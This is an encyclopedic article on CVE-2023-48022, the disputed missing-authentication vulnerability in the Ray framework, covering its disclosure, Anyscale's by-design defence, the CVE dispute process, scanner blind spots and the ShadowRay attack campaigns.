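# CVE-2023-48022: the disputed missing-authentication vulnerability in Ray

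## Ray and the vulnerabilities reported in 2023

CVE-2023-48022 identifies a security weakness in Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs, particularly AI workloads, across many computers. The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported that Ray's default configuration let anyone who could reach it over a network run code without logging in. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray and sells a managed version of it, replied that Ray works this way on purpose. The entry in the public list of vulnerabilities is therefore tagged "disputed", which means that a party contests it but doesn't indicate who is right. Ray's developers added an optional check on requests in version 2.52.0 and moved to authentication by default in 2026.

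### How Ray runs a job

Ray divides computing work among many machines. Developers need to do this for models with billions of parameters, which do not fit into the memory of one machine, according to VentureBeat's *ShadowRay vulnerability on Ray framework exposes thousands of AI workloads*. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* lists machine learning, scientific computing and data processing among Ray's uses. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023) named OpenAI, Spotify, Uber, Netflix and Instacart as users and reported that Amazon had built Ray into many of its cloud services. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. Bishop Fox reported that by November 2023 developers had copied Ray's source repository more than 4,900 times, and its ready-made container image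 had been downloaded about five million times. The download figure does not measure the number of users, because automated systems often download the same image repeatedly.

A Ray cluster consists of a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which supply most of the computing power. The Ray dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster, comes with the Jobs API, a web interface that programs use to submit work. Both use port 8265 by default. A port is a numbered connection point on a networked machine.

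Suppose a researcher has a training script on a laptop. Ray's client library packs the folder that holds the script, uploads it, and sends the Jobs API a short structured message with the command that starts the program (the "entrypoint"), an identifier, a description of the software environment, and the number of processors and graphics chips to reserve. The Jobs API returns a job number, and a machine in the cluster runs the command. The script then connects to Ray from inside the cluster and submits the functions that its author marked as remote. Ray runs each one on a node with free capacity, often a worker, and returns the result. Meanwhile, the client can check whether the job is pending, running or finished, and at the end it fetches the log of everything the program printed.

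The entrypoint need not start a Python script. It is a shell command, so it can be anything the operating system will run.

A Python program outside the cluster can also connect to it directly through the Ray Client, on port 10001 by default, and run remote functions there without submitting a job.

### CVE records and severity scores

A CVE record is a short public entry for one vulnerability. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023), the raw record for another of the Ray flaws, contains a number, the dates MITRE reserved and published it (13 and 28 November 2023), and a one-sentence description with a note on the vendor's position. It also has links to Bishop Fox's advisory and Ray's security documentation, and the "disputed" tag. MITRE, the US nonprofit that operates the CVE Program, issues numbers alongside other bodies, including huntr, a bug bounty platform that pays researchers for flaws they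 find in open-source software. huntr issued the three lower Ray numbers, and MITRE issued the two higher ones.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds to the record. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2023-6021* (2023) shows a typical case, in which analysts entered a severity score, a standard code for the type of weakness, and the affected product on 24 November 2023.

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 using eight metrics. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) gives CVE-2023-48022 the most severe value on seven of them: the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no account and no action by a victim, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. On the eighth, it records that the damage does not cross from the vulnerable component into another. The CVSS formula turns the four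 metrics for ease of attack into 3.9 points and the three for damage into 5.9. The total of 9.8 is rated "critical" and is the maximum for a flaw that does not cross into another component.

These answers are judgements, and scorers revise them. huntr at first rated CVE-2023-6021 as affecting other components and allowing some tampering. It withdrew both answers on 29 November, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.5 under the formula. The base score also doesn't reflect whether a particular cluster is behind a firewall. This matters a good deal for Ray, because Anyscale responded to the report by saying that users must keep strangers away from the cluster.

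### What the missing login allowed

Bishop Fox listed Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. In both versions, the dashboard, its Jobs API and the Ray Client required no authentication. Anyone who could connect to port 8265 or 10001 could submit jobs, delete existing ones and read sensitive information.

The testers gave the Jobs API a harmless command in place of a program. The command prints the machine's list of user accounts, a common way to show that one can run code on a system. The API returned a job number, and a second request retrieved the log containing the list. Neither request included a password, key or token. The testers got the same list by sending a small Python script through Ray's own client library, and again through the Ray Client, a method that Bishop Fox believed nobody had published before. They ran the Jobs API tests against a local address, but a remote attacker would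 only have to change the address.

In this demonstration, the testers sent well-formed requests of the kind that data scientists send every day, and Ray handled them correctly. The complaint is about who is allowed to send them. Most entries in a vulnerability database instead describe a programmer's mistake that lets an attacker do something the software was never meant to do.

Berenice Flores Garcia, a senior security consultant at Bishop Fox, told Dark Reading that an attacker needed only access to the ports and some basic Python, and that an exposed dashboard was very easy to find. The access could come from the internet or a local network, so a firewall at the edge of a company's network would not stop an intruder already inside.

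Such an intruder gains operating-system access to every node in the cluster, and to whatever data, scripts and files the cluster stores. On Amazon's cloud the damage could go further, because an intruder whose code runs on a node can try to collect the temporary credentials that Amazon supplies to each virtual machine at an internal address. By default, Ray nodes had full permissions over EC2, Amazon's service for virtual machines, and S3, its file storage.

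Bishop Fox demonstrated the theft with a different flaw, CVE-2023-48023. The dashboard had a function that fetched any web address a user gave it. The testers pointed it at the internal address and received working credentials. They used these to change the start-up settings of an existing virtual machine so that, at its next boot, it opened a connection back to them with full administrator rights. In another test, they used a file-reading flaw, CVE-2023-6021, to copy the private key that Ray's machines use to log in to one another, and then logged in with it. Both flaws were ordinary bugs that a patch could fix, but strangers could exploit them because the dashboard did not require a login.

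Ray did offer one protection, mutual TLS, which its documentation described as optional. With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present a certificate, and a caller without a valid one cannot connect. This controls who may connect (authentication) but not what each person may do after connecting (authorization), and Bishop Fox found no sign that Ray had any authorization model. An administrator who turned on mutual TLS could not, for instance, let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting that colleague run jobs, because every certificate holder had full access to the cluster.

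### The five records

Five CVE records for Ray appeared within two weeks in November 2023. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Anyscale Ray* (2024) describes them together, and the table adds the reporters and the fixes.

| CVE record | Flaw | Who reported it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6019 | Command injection: text in a dashboard web address ran as an operating-system command | Sierra Haex, through huntr | Yes: 2.8.1 according to the record, probably 2.8.0 |
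| CVE-2023-6020 | File reading through the dashboard's directory of static files | A researcher on huntr | Yes: 2.8.1 according to the record, probably 2.8.0 |
| CVE-2023-6021 | File reading through the log interface | Dan McInerney, through huntr; Bishop Fox, to Anyscale | Yes: 2.8.1 |
| CVE-2023-48022 | Missing authentication on the Jobs API and Ray Client | Bishop Fox, to Anyscale; Sierra Haex, through huntr | Not in 2023; optional token authentication from 2.52.0 |
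| CVE-2023-48023 | Server-side request forgery: the dashboard fetched any web address on request | Harry Ha, through huntr; Bishop Fox, to Anyscale | Yes: 2.8.1 |

It is unclear which version fixed the flaws in the first two rows. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-6019* (2023) and Vulners' *GHSA-6CXR-8Q3M-JWRR* both put the fix at "2.8.1+". But Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) reported that two of the four repairs had gone into Ray 2.8 before the records came out. The release notes for 2.8.1, which Safety reproduces, mention only a limit on which files the log interface can read and a rebuilt Logs page. Those changes match CVE-2023-6021 and CVE-2023-48023, so the command injection and the static-file flaw would be the ones fixed in 2.8. The difference hardly matters to users, since 2.8.1 includes all four fixes.

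A "disputed" tag does not show whether a flaw has been fixed. Anyscale fixed the request-forgery flaw, but NVD's *CVE-2023-48023* marks it as disputed and includes the same vendor note as NVD's *CVE-2023-48022*.

### How the reports came out

Two groups examined Ray in the same weeks of 2023 and reported by separate routes. Bishop Fox found its three flaws on 22 August, wrote directly to Anyscale on 28 August, and lists an acknowledgment from the company on 29 August. It then waited for a 90-day disclosure window, the time a researcher gives a vendor to fix flaws before publishing them. Anyscale did not come to share Bishop Fox's view of the missing login.

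The other reports went to huntr, which the AI-security company Protect AI bought in August 2023, as huntr told its users. Protect AI's *ShadowRay* describes how Sierra Haex, an outside researcher, and Dan McInerney, a Protect AI employee, set aside an afternoon to examine Ray and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. Haex discovered the main one, that Ray ran code without requiring authentication. Haex described it in two huntr reports, and a variation dated 30 August concerned another Ray interface, on port 52365.

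Both reports were closed because Anyscale held that the behavior was intended. According to Protect AI, Ray's maintainers classed the findings as informational, and Protect AI chose not to issue CVE numbers for all of them out of respect for the maintainers' wishes. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Found in Ray AI Framework* reads as if Bishop Fox had submitted the closed reports, but Bishop Fox was describing the closure of the huntr reports.

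Protect AI published first, on 16 November. The list from Protect AI (2023) covered several AI tools, whose maintainers had all had at least 45 days' notice. Its entry for Ray was the command injection, and it did not include the missing login. Yet Protect AI released, at the same time, a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, that ran code through the open job interface. In *Ray Agent Job RCE*, a Metasploit module for the same weakness, byt3bl33d3r and Yokoyama call the behavior "intended functionality" and add that Ray has no authentication by default. Protect AI later explained that it had built its public collection of exploits because it remained convinced of the risk. A Ray user who followed the November list and installed the fix for the command injection would still have had an open Jobs API, and a working tool for attacking it was by then free to download.

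Bishop Fox followed on 27 November, publishing all three of its findings, two of which Protect AI's researchers had already reported. It initially swapped the CVE numbers of the missing login and the request forgery. The record for CVE-2023-48022 appeared the next day. Protect AI had decided against a CVE number for the missing login, so without this second, independent report there might well have been no record.

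One date in the advisory is doubtful. Bishop Fox writes that Harry Ha reported the request-forgery flaw to Protect AI on 21 July 2022. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting ray package* (2023) confirms the credit to Ha but not the date, and SecurityWeek puts the report in the summer of 2023. Ha could have reported the flaw through huntr in 2022, because Protect AI noted when it announced its purchase of huntr that huntr had existed since 2020, but the report would then have gone to the previous owner. The other dated reports are all from August 2023, so 2022 is more likely a mistake for 2023. A fix was released more than sixteen months after the report if 2022 is right, and a little over four months after it if the year was 2023.

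On 30 November, Anyscale publicly responded that four of the five bugs had fixes and that the fifth, the lack of authentication, was in its opinion neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray 2.8.1 came out on 1 December. On 4 December, Bishop Fox updated its advisory to say that Ray still did not support authentication. It advised users to run their clusters on isolated networks, access them through a guarded gateway machine, and put any dashboard that had to be reachable from outside behind a proxy server that required a login.

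## Anyscale's case that the behavior was by design

In a post of 30 November 2023, Anyscale argued that Ray is designed to provide remote code execution, the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. Security researchers usually treat this as one of the worst results of an attack. Because a Ray cluster exists to run whatever its users send, Anyscale draws the security boundary, inside which the system trusts every user and request, around the whole cluster. The dashboard and the Jobs API are inside that boundary, so anyone who can send them a request may run code, and users must rely on their network to keep strangers out. On this view, a cluster that runs a stranger's job is working correctly, and whoever let the stranger reach it is at fault.

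Anyscale illustrated this with the command injection, which it agreed was a bug. Anyone who could insert a command into a dashboard URL could also have used the Jobs API to run it, so the bug gave them no additional privilege.

The illustration does little to justify the missing login. The injection adds nothing only because the Jobs API already accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, and the dispute is over whether it should. The argument therefore depends on where Anyscale draws the boundary. Ray's purpose can't settle the dispute, because other software built to run commands checks who is sending them. SSH, the standard tool for controlling a remote machine, runs whatever its users type, but it normally requires a password or a key first.

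### Who counts as authorized

The argument is valid if everyone who can reach the cluster has permission to use it. Saglam (2026) states this condition in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post for Anyscale, writing that every machine and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized" to submit work. In most organizations, an administrator decides who is authorized. With Ray, a network connection was enough, and many people and programs have network access that nobody intended as permission to submit work.

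An office network, for example, connects the data scientists who use Ray, but also colleagues in other departments, visitors, and any laptop that has picked up malware. Anyscale's only example of an untrusted machine in November 2023 was the public internet, so a team that kept its cluster on the office network could reasonably have believed that it had followed the instructions. Saglam later gave stricter advice, warning that other devices on an office or home network can reach a dashboard on a developer's machine if the developer has opened it to the network, and recommending that the boundary be drawn as tightly as the work allows. Researchers showed in 2025 that even a web page open in a developer's browser can send requests from inside the boundary.

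Shared cloud systems raise the same problem between teams. Many companies run Ray on Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs, called containers, across a pool of machines. Google Cloud describes how to divide one Kubernetes system into named compartments, each with its own Ray cluster, so that users can reach only the cluster assigned to them. Google cautions that this is enough only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data, and suggests separate Kubernetes systems for anyone who needs stronger separation.

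Anyscale's argument is stronger for misconfigured firewalls. An owner who leaves a port open to the internet has broken the one condition that Anyscale set, and the same mistake would endanger many other internal services. But the consequences are unusually severe with Ray, because anyone who finds the port can run any command on the cluster.

### Why Anyscale repaired the other four flaws

If a bug inside the boundary gives nobody a new privilege, Anyscale had little security reason to fix the other four flaws. Someone who can run commands on a cluster can already read its files and send web requests from it. Anyscale still fixed all four, without explaining why beyond calling them bugs.

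The most likely reason is that nobody had intended these behaviors or would miss them. Data scientists don't need a web address that turns into a shell command, but requiring a login would change how every program connects to the cluster. The security firm Oligo, which reported attacks on Ray clusters in 2024, partly supports this reading. According to its *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Anyscale recognized the missing control as technical debt, meaning work it had put off because it was complex and might break existing programs. The November post doesn't mention this reason.

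The repairs could also matter for security where an administrator has set up a proxy server that lets colleagues view the dashboard but blocks them from submitting jobs. The command injection could have let those colleagues get around the block. So Anyscale's claim about privilege holds only where the Jobs API is as easy to reach as the rest of the dashboard.

### The worry about false confidence

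Anyscale also wrote that it had considered adding authentication very seriously, but feared that users would put too much trust in a mechanism that might provide only "the facade of security".

The fear has some basis, because attackers can run code on Ray by several routes. Bishop Fox did so through the Ray Client as well as the Jobs API. Ray's components also exchange Python objects in a format that can run code when the receiving program unpacks it. A login on the dashboard alone would have left these other routes open, and a user who saw the login page might have concluded that the firewall was no longer needed.

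However, authentication would do more harm than good only if it led many users to expose their clusters and then failed to stop attackers. A working login would protect those users, as well as users whose firewall failed for some unrelated reason, who had no protection under Anyscale's design. This is the usual argument for defense in depth, the practice of using several protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Anyscale offered no evidence on how many users would become less careful if Ray had authentication.

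Ray's developers had also dealt with the worry about false confidence before. An early version of Ray's *Security* page acknowledged that running Ray on a secured network is "not always feasible". It offered an optional password for Redis, the database that Ray then used for its internal records, but said that the password did not replace a firewall. The developers later added a similar caveat to encryption between Ray's components, and now include one with token authentication. Such a warning may not reach everyone, but it is a less drastic way to address false confidence than having no login.

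Anyscale conceded in the same post that "reasonable minds can differ". It still believed that organizations should not rely on controls inside Ray, but it agreed that authentication could be useful as one layer among several and promised to add it in a future release, without giving a date. Version 2.52.0, with optional token authentication, came out on 26 November 2025, four days short of two years later. The concession narrows the disagreement a good deal, because if a login is useful as an extra layer, then leaving it out made Ray less protected, whether or not one calls the omission a vulnerability.

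### What the documentation asked of users

Anyscale's argument depends on the assumption that users knew about the boundary. Before the dispute, the early security page already included the instruction to run Ray on a secure network with no ports open to the public. But that page listed unauthorized access to Redis as the most common threat. A reader who secured Redis would not have learned from that warning that the dashboard also accepted commands.

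The disclosure led to clearer warnings. According to Bishop Fox, Anyscale had updated its documentation by 4 December 2023 to describe the danger of exposing Ray's services without additional controls. The history of Ray's *SECURITY.md* (2022), a short policy file stored with the source code, includes a change from 26 March 2024 that made the security documentation "more precise about Ray Client, Dashboard, Jobs".

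A later copy of Ray's *Security* page, from before Ray had token authentication, is much more direct than the Redis-era version. It warns that anyone with access to the ports of the dashboard, the Jobs API or the Ray Client can run arbitrary code on the cluster. It isn't clear how much of this wording predates the disclosure.

The page lists three requirements for users. They must keep Ray's traffic on an isolated network, with strict network controls or an external login in front of the dashboard and similar services. They must run only code they trust, because Ray does not distinguish "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection". (A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence.) They must also use separate clusters for work that needs to be isolated, because Ray does not isolate jobs from one another or limit what each developer can do.

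The developers divide these duties between the people who write Ray programs and the "platform providers", who supply the machines and are responsible for the network. This works in a company with a team for each role, but a researcher who rents a few cloud machines has to do both jobs, perhaps without any training in network security. Some providers have since taken on more of the work. Version 3.0 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform, for example, enforces Ray's recommended network restrictions by default.

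Ray's current *Security* page keeps all of these instructions and adds a fourth, to turn on token authentication. It presents the token as an addition to a controlled network, not a substitute for one.

### Deployment templates and the dashboard's address

Oligo mainly objected to Anyscale's position on the grounds that Ray's deployment material worked against its warnings. According to Oligo, the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes, and KubeRay, the tool that manages Ray clusters there, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Oligo also blamed GitHub templates that companies use to set up Ray in the cloud. It claimed that these left clusters open because the dashboard "always binds" to all network interfaces, and that port forwarding could then expose it to the internet.

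A program can listen on all of a machine's network interfaces (its connections to networks) or only on the loopback address, which other machines cannot reach. The word "always" in Oligo's claim is wrong, because Ray's `--dashboard-host` setting controls where the dashboard listens. Saglam advises users to search their configurations for the value `0.0.0.0`, which opens the dashboard on all interfaces, and to keep it only where they need it. Rapid7's description of a different Ray flaw, from 2026, gives the same value as an example of how the dashboard becomes reachable. Both treat the value as a choice, which implies that a cluster started without it keeps its dashboard to the local machine.

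The criticism of the templates is stronger. Saglam lists cluster configurations, container images and Helm charts (installation templates for Kubernetes) as places where users may find the open setting, so a user could have it without choosing it. There is a practical reason to include it, since a dashboard that listens only on the loopback address inside a container is of little use to anyone working outside that container. Opening the dashboard to all interfaces doesn't put it on the internet by itself, because someone must also forward the port or give the machine a public address. But it does leave the user's network as the only protection.

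Users also had to check services other than the dashboard. In a thread on Ray's discussion forum, *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a user found that another Ray service was listening on all interfaces and wrote a firewall rule to block outsiders. The user understood the boundary and was trying to enforce it, but still worried that other Ray ports might be vulnerable. They considered mutual TLS too tedious for simple use and asked for software that was safe by default.

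### How the record came to carry the "disputed" tag

The CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability in November 2023. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) left most decisions to the organizations that issue CVE numbers, with three guidelines: an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, should count if it violates the product's security policy, and may count if it only has a negative impact. Anyscale refused to consider the behavior a vulnerability, so the first guideline did not apply, and its security boundary arguably ruled out the second. MITRE could still issue a number under the third.

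Under the dispute policy in force at the time, the CVE Program (2022) allowed a vendor, a maintainer or a third party with a valid point of view to contest a record. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The disputing party sends written reasons, preferably with evidence such as the product's security policy, to the organization that issued the number.
2. That organization acknowledges the dispute within three business days and normally decides within another five.
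3. If it accepts the dispute, it changes the record. If it does not, or if the change is unsatisfactory, the disputing party can appeal to the organizations that supervise it.
4. A panel called the Council of Roots may take up the case at the end, and its decision is final.

Some records carry the tag from the start because the original report shows that a bug exists but people disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. In the policy's example of a dispute, which closely resembles the Ray case, an outside researcher reports a flaw and the vendor believes that the technology is "behaving as intended". The tag is appropriate when the available information can't prove either side right. Under the policy, a patch does not prove that a vulnerability exists, so the request-forgery record could stay disputed after Anyscale had fixed the flaw.

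The CVE Program rejects a record when the issue is clearly not a vulnerability, but keeps a disputed record in the list with a short note on the objection. The note in NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) gives Anyscale's boundary argument, that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation states that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. It leaves out Anyscale's worry about false confidence and its concession that others could reasonably disagree. A later addition mentions that users of version 2.52.0 and above can choose token authentication.

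It is unclear whether Anyscale filed a formal dispute or MITRE added the tag on its own initiative. CVE records have no easily readable history, according to runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) by Tod Beardsley, a member of the board that oversees the CVE Program. Beardsley counted 126 records still marked as disputed among the 31,103 numbered for 2023, or about 0.4 percent. Another 17 from that year had gone from disputed to rejected. Beardsley advises security teams to look into why each record is disputed, which is feasible with so few cases.

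The CVE Program has since given its numbering organizations firmer guidance, instructing them in the *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025) to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Such changes do not apply retroactively to published records, so a dispute like the one over Ray can last indefinitely. Members of the CVE Board have discussed letting a group with varied perspectives make a final decision in such cases, while others saw more value in showing users both sides.

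## Why scanners missed it and how it came to be called a shadow vulnerability

Most teams rely on dependency scanners, which compare a project's packages with databases of known vulnerabilities. In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that the "disputed" tag had hidden CVE-2023-48022 from most of these scanners while attackers were exploiting it. The tag did hide the record in one important database, but poor data about which package and versions the record covered caused much of the problem. At least one scanner's database listed the flaw on the day MITRE published the record.

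### How a dependency scanner works

A dependency scanner typically works in four steps:

1. It lists the packages in a project with their exact versions, for example `ray 2.8.0`.
2. It looks up each name and version in one or more vulnerability databases.
3. It filters the matches, dropping records that a database has withdrawn and, in some tools, those with a "disputed" tag.
4. It reports the rest, usually with a severity score and the version that fixes each flaw.

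The second step is difficult because databases identify software in different ways. NVD uses vendor and product names, here "anyscale" and "ray". Python developers install Ray under a package name from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, has to connect the two. Lowe (2026) explains in *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data* that CVE and NVD records often lack package names, so OSV gets them from advisories by GitHub, the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) and similar groups. OSV can use a CVE record alone to determine only which versions of the public source code have the flaw. A scanner that queries OSV for the PyPI package `ray` therefore depends on GitHub or PyPA having an advisory for it.

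None of these steps involves contacting a running cluster, so a dependency scanner gives the same result for a Ray cluster on an isolated network as for one whose Jobs API is open to the internet.

### How OSV and GitHub lost the record

When Oligo looked in March 2024, OSV had no entry for the flaw. More than a year later, *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (Leitschuh, 2025), a post for the security company Socket, explained that Google's software for converting NVD records had treated every disputed record as withdrawn. Andrew Pollock, who wrote the conversion, told Leitschuh that this was meant to err on the side of avoiding false alarms, and acknowledged that it came from confusing disputed records, which stay in the CVE list, with rejected ones. After Leitschuh raised the matter with OSV's maintainers on 28 August 2025, they changed one line of code, which restored more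 than 500 records.

That change probably did little for Ray users whose scanners search by package name. They needed a reviewed advisory from GitHub, which does not send alerts for unreviewed ones. GitHub copied the CVE record into its advisory database on 28 November 2023, but OSV's copy of the advisory, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), dates GitHub's review to 30 September 2025, 22 months later. Leitschuh, who had submitted a correction, thought that GitHub had the same problem with disputed records as OSV. It isn't clear that the disputed tag caused the delay, since an unreviewed advisory produces no alerts whether or not anyone disputes it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026) shows that PyPA did not publish its own advisory until 29 June 2026.

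GitHub had briefly offered a usable warning before then. On 11 February 2025, MITRE published a second record, CVE-2024-57000, for remote code execution in Ray 2.9.3 to 2.40.0, and GitHub reviewed it the next day. On 14 February, MITRE rejected the new record, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-57000* (2025), and GitHub withdrew its advisory. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Withdrawn Advisory* (2025) explains that it duplicated CVE-2023-48022. The remaining advisory lacked the reviewed list of versions that the withdrawn one had, so scanners that relied on GitHub had nothing to match for another seven and a half months.

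Oligo wrote that many scanners ignore disputed records, but it named only one database, OSV, that lacked this one. Safety, which sells a scanner for Python projects, created an entry for the vulnerability on 28 November 2023. In Grype, an open-source scanner, the disputed tag had no effect on records from NVD. According to westonsteimel in *Set disputed status for grype db vulnerability handles*, this was because Grype read each record's status from one field while NVD stored the tag in another.

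### Checking two installations

A scanner that found the record could still miss the flaw because the record listed too few versions. Bishop Fox had tested Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and MITRE put those two versions in the CVE description but entered "n/a" in the product and version fields that software reads. By June 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had filled in the same two versions. OSV's own version of the CVE record takes them from NVD's product entries, which list them individually and give no range. But every Ray release before 2.52.0 lacked token authentication, including those between and after the two that Bishop Fox tested.

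Suppose one team runs Ray 2.8.0 and another runs a later release, which for March 2024 can be 2.9.3 because 2.40.0 did not exist yet. The table assumes that NVD's product entries were already in place then. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, was citing NVD for the two versions by 28 March.

| Installation and date | NVD | OSV's own CVE record | GitHub advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
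| 2.8.0, March 2024 | Match, unless the scanner drops disputed records | No record | No match, because GitHub had not reviewed it |
| 2.9.3, March 2024 | No match | No record | No match, because GitHub had not reviewed it |
| 2.8.0, late 2026 | Match, unless the scanner drops disputed records | Match by source-code version, not by package name | Match |
| 2.40.0, late 2026 | No match | No match | Match |

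In March 2024, a team that had kept its software up to date was therefore less likely to get a warning than one that had not. The version data alone was enough to cause this, even in a scanner that reported every disputed record.

GitHub's advisory now covers every version up to 2.49.2, as does PyPA's, and neither names a fixed version. The range probably stops there because 2.49.2 was the latest release when GitHub reviewed the advisory. It omits 2.50 and 2.51, which came out before Ray added token authentication and were just as open. A team that upgrades from 2.49.2 to 2.50 will see the alert disappear even though the Jobs API hasn't changed. The same happens to a team that moves to 2.52.0 and leaves the optional token check off.

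Two commercial databases recommended an upgrade that didn't fix the flaw. Mend listed the flaw but recommended upgrading to 2.8.1, which fixed the other flaws and left the Jobs API without a login. Snyk's *ray@2.8.0 vulnerabilities* also gives 2.8.1 as the fix. It attributes the flaw to `/log_proxy`, the dashboard function behind the request forgery, but describes an attack through the Jobs API. Users who followed either recommendation would have had reason to think the problem was solved, which is arguably worse than getting no alert.

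### The swapped numbers

Snyk's entry is one of several that conflate the missing login with the request forgery. Bishop Fox had swapped the two CVE numbers in its original advisory and corrected them a week later, on 4 December 2023. The corrected advisory classifies CVE-2023-48022 as CWE-306 (missing authentication for a critical function) and CVE-2023-48023 as CWE-918 (server-side request forgery).

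NVD and CISA still label both records CWE-918. Tenable and Mend use the same code in their own entries for the missing login, and GitHub lists it alongside CWE-829, which covers software that takes in functions from an untrusted source. None of them uses CWE-306.

The swap may explain the label. An analyst who followed the link in the new record during that first week would have found CVE-2023-48022 above a description of a request forgery. One sign that the mistake may have spread this way is Snyk's entry for the request forgery, published on 30 November, four days before the correction. It quotes an NVD score of 9.8, which is the score for the missing login; NVD's *CVE-2023-48023 Detail* gives the request forgery 9.1.

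But nobody has established that the swap caused NVD's error. NVD correctly rates the missing login as able to shut a system down and the request forgery as not, so whoever scored them seems to have known which was which. CISA added its label in 2024, after the correction, and may have copied NVD. Whatever the cause, a security team that sorts its alerts by type of weakness would file the missing login under request forgery, a bug that Anyscale had already fixed.

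### Testing a live port

A network scanner avoids most of these problems because it doesn't need to know which version is installed. It connects to a machine and checks whether a service answers without a login. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) describes such a check for the Nessus scanner. Tenable released the check on 19 April 2024, nearly five months after the CVE record. It looks for a Ray dashboard over the network and tests the flaw by exploiting it. Tenable advises reviewing the security boundary and adding layers of defense, and doesn't mention upgrading.

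This test suits the dispute better than a version check does. An open cluster fails whether it runs Ray 2.8.0 or 2.40.0, and a cluster that outsiders can't reach passes, as Anyscale would say it should. But the result depends on where and when the scan runs. A scan from the internet won't reveal that everyone in an office can submit jobs, and a cluster that runs only for a few hours of training may be gone before the next scan.

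### Oligo's evidence of attacks

The dispute over Ray's design became a practical matter in March 2024, when Oligo reported that its researchers had found hundreds of compromised clusters. Most already contained cryptocurrency-mining software or a reverse shell, a program that connects out to an attacker and runs the commands it receives. Graphics chips suit some kinds of mining, and they were scarce and expensive at the time.

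The attackers used the Jobs API much as Bishop Fox had. In one job that Oligo recovered, they submitted an encoded Python program. When the cluster ran it, the program looked up a web address belonging to Interactsh, a free service that testers use to detect such lookups. From the lookup, the attackers learned that their code had run and what the machine's network address was. Other jobs tried to print Linux's file of hashed passwords, and the clusters' job histories showed that this had worked several times.

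Oligo also found database passwords, private keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack on the machines. It mostly describes what an attacker could have done with these credentials, and their presence does not show that anyone used them.

The earliest mining software that Oligo noticed was installed on 21 February 2024. Public internet-scanning data showed that the machine's address had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, and Oligo inferred that the breach might have begun before the flaw became public. Elsewhere in the same report, Oligo treats the September date as the first evidence of an attack and uses it to claim that attackers had been active for seven months. February 2024 is the firmer date, because an open port shows only that a connection was possible.

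Oligo's best-known figure is its estimate that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. The only price it gave was $858,480, the amount Amazon could charge for a year's use of one machine with graphics chips. At that price, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not publish a count of machines or say how long the attackers had used each one, and the estimate does not measure what victims lost. Six months later, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2024) wrote in Oligo's *Shining a Light on Shadow Vulnerabilities* that attackers had stolen "millions of dollars’ worth" of computing resources.

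The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo reports thousands of compromised servers in its headline and hundreds of clusters in its text. Both can be true, since a cluster contains many machines. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards on 28 March 2024. That fits hundreds of clusters reasonably well, but the count covers machines attackers could reach, whether or not they had been compromised, and some owners may have closed their ports by then.

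Oligo sells software that monitors running programs for signs of an attack. Its report recommends this kind of monitoring and calls such attacks undetectable with static tools, which Safety's entry contradicts. The company had a commercial reason to stress the failures of scanners, but this is little reason to doubt the mining software and job histories it found. VulnCheck, another security company, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in August 2024. CISA's better-known list still omitted it in October 2025. According to Leitschuh, this is because CISA lists only flaws for which there is a clear action to take, and Anyscale had not issued a patch.

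In November 2025, Oligo reported a second campaign. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers used the same flaw to turn Ray clusters into a self-spreading botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers "exposed to the internet", up from a few thousand in the first investigation. The count covers exposed servers, whether or not attackers broke into them. It's also unclear whether the figure counts machines, because the abstract of a June 2026 talk at a conference of OWASP (2026), a software security nonprofit, gives the same number for "endpoints", and one machine can have several.

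### Anyscale's port checker

Anyscale responded to the first report on 27 March 2024. According to TechTarget, the company had received no reports of exploitation, although Oligo had told it about evidence of attacks. Anyscale may have meant reports from its own users. In its post, Anyscale called the affected clusters "misconfigured" and released a free tool to help users check whether their own were affected. It said clusters on its paid service were safe because they had authentication enabled.

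The user runs a small script on the head node, and on each worker node for a more thorough check. The script queries Ray for the ports it is using and sends the list to a server that Anyscale operates. The server tries to connect to those ports at the address the list came from, and the script prints either "OK" or a warning with the open ports.

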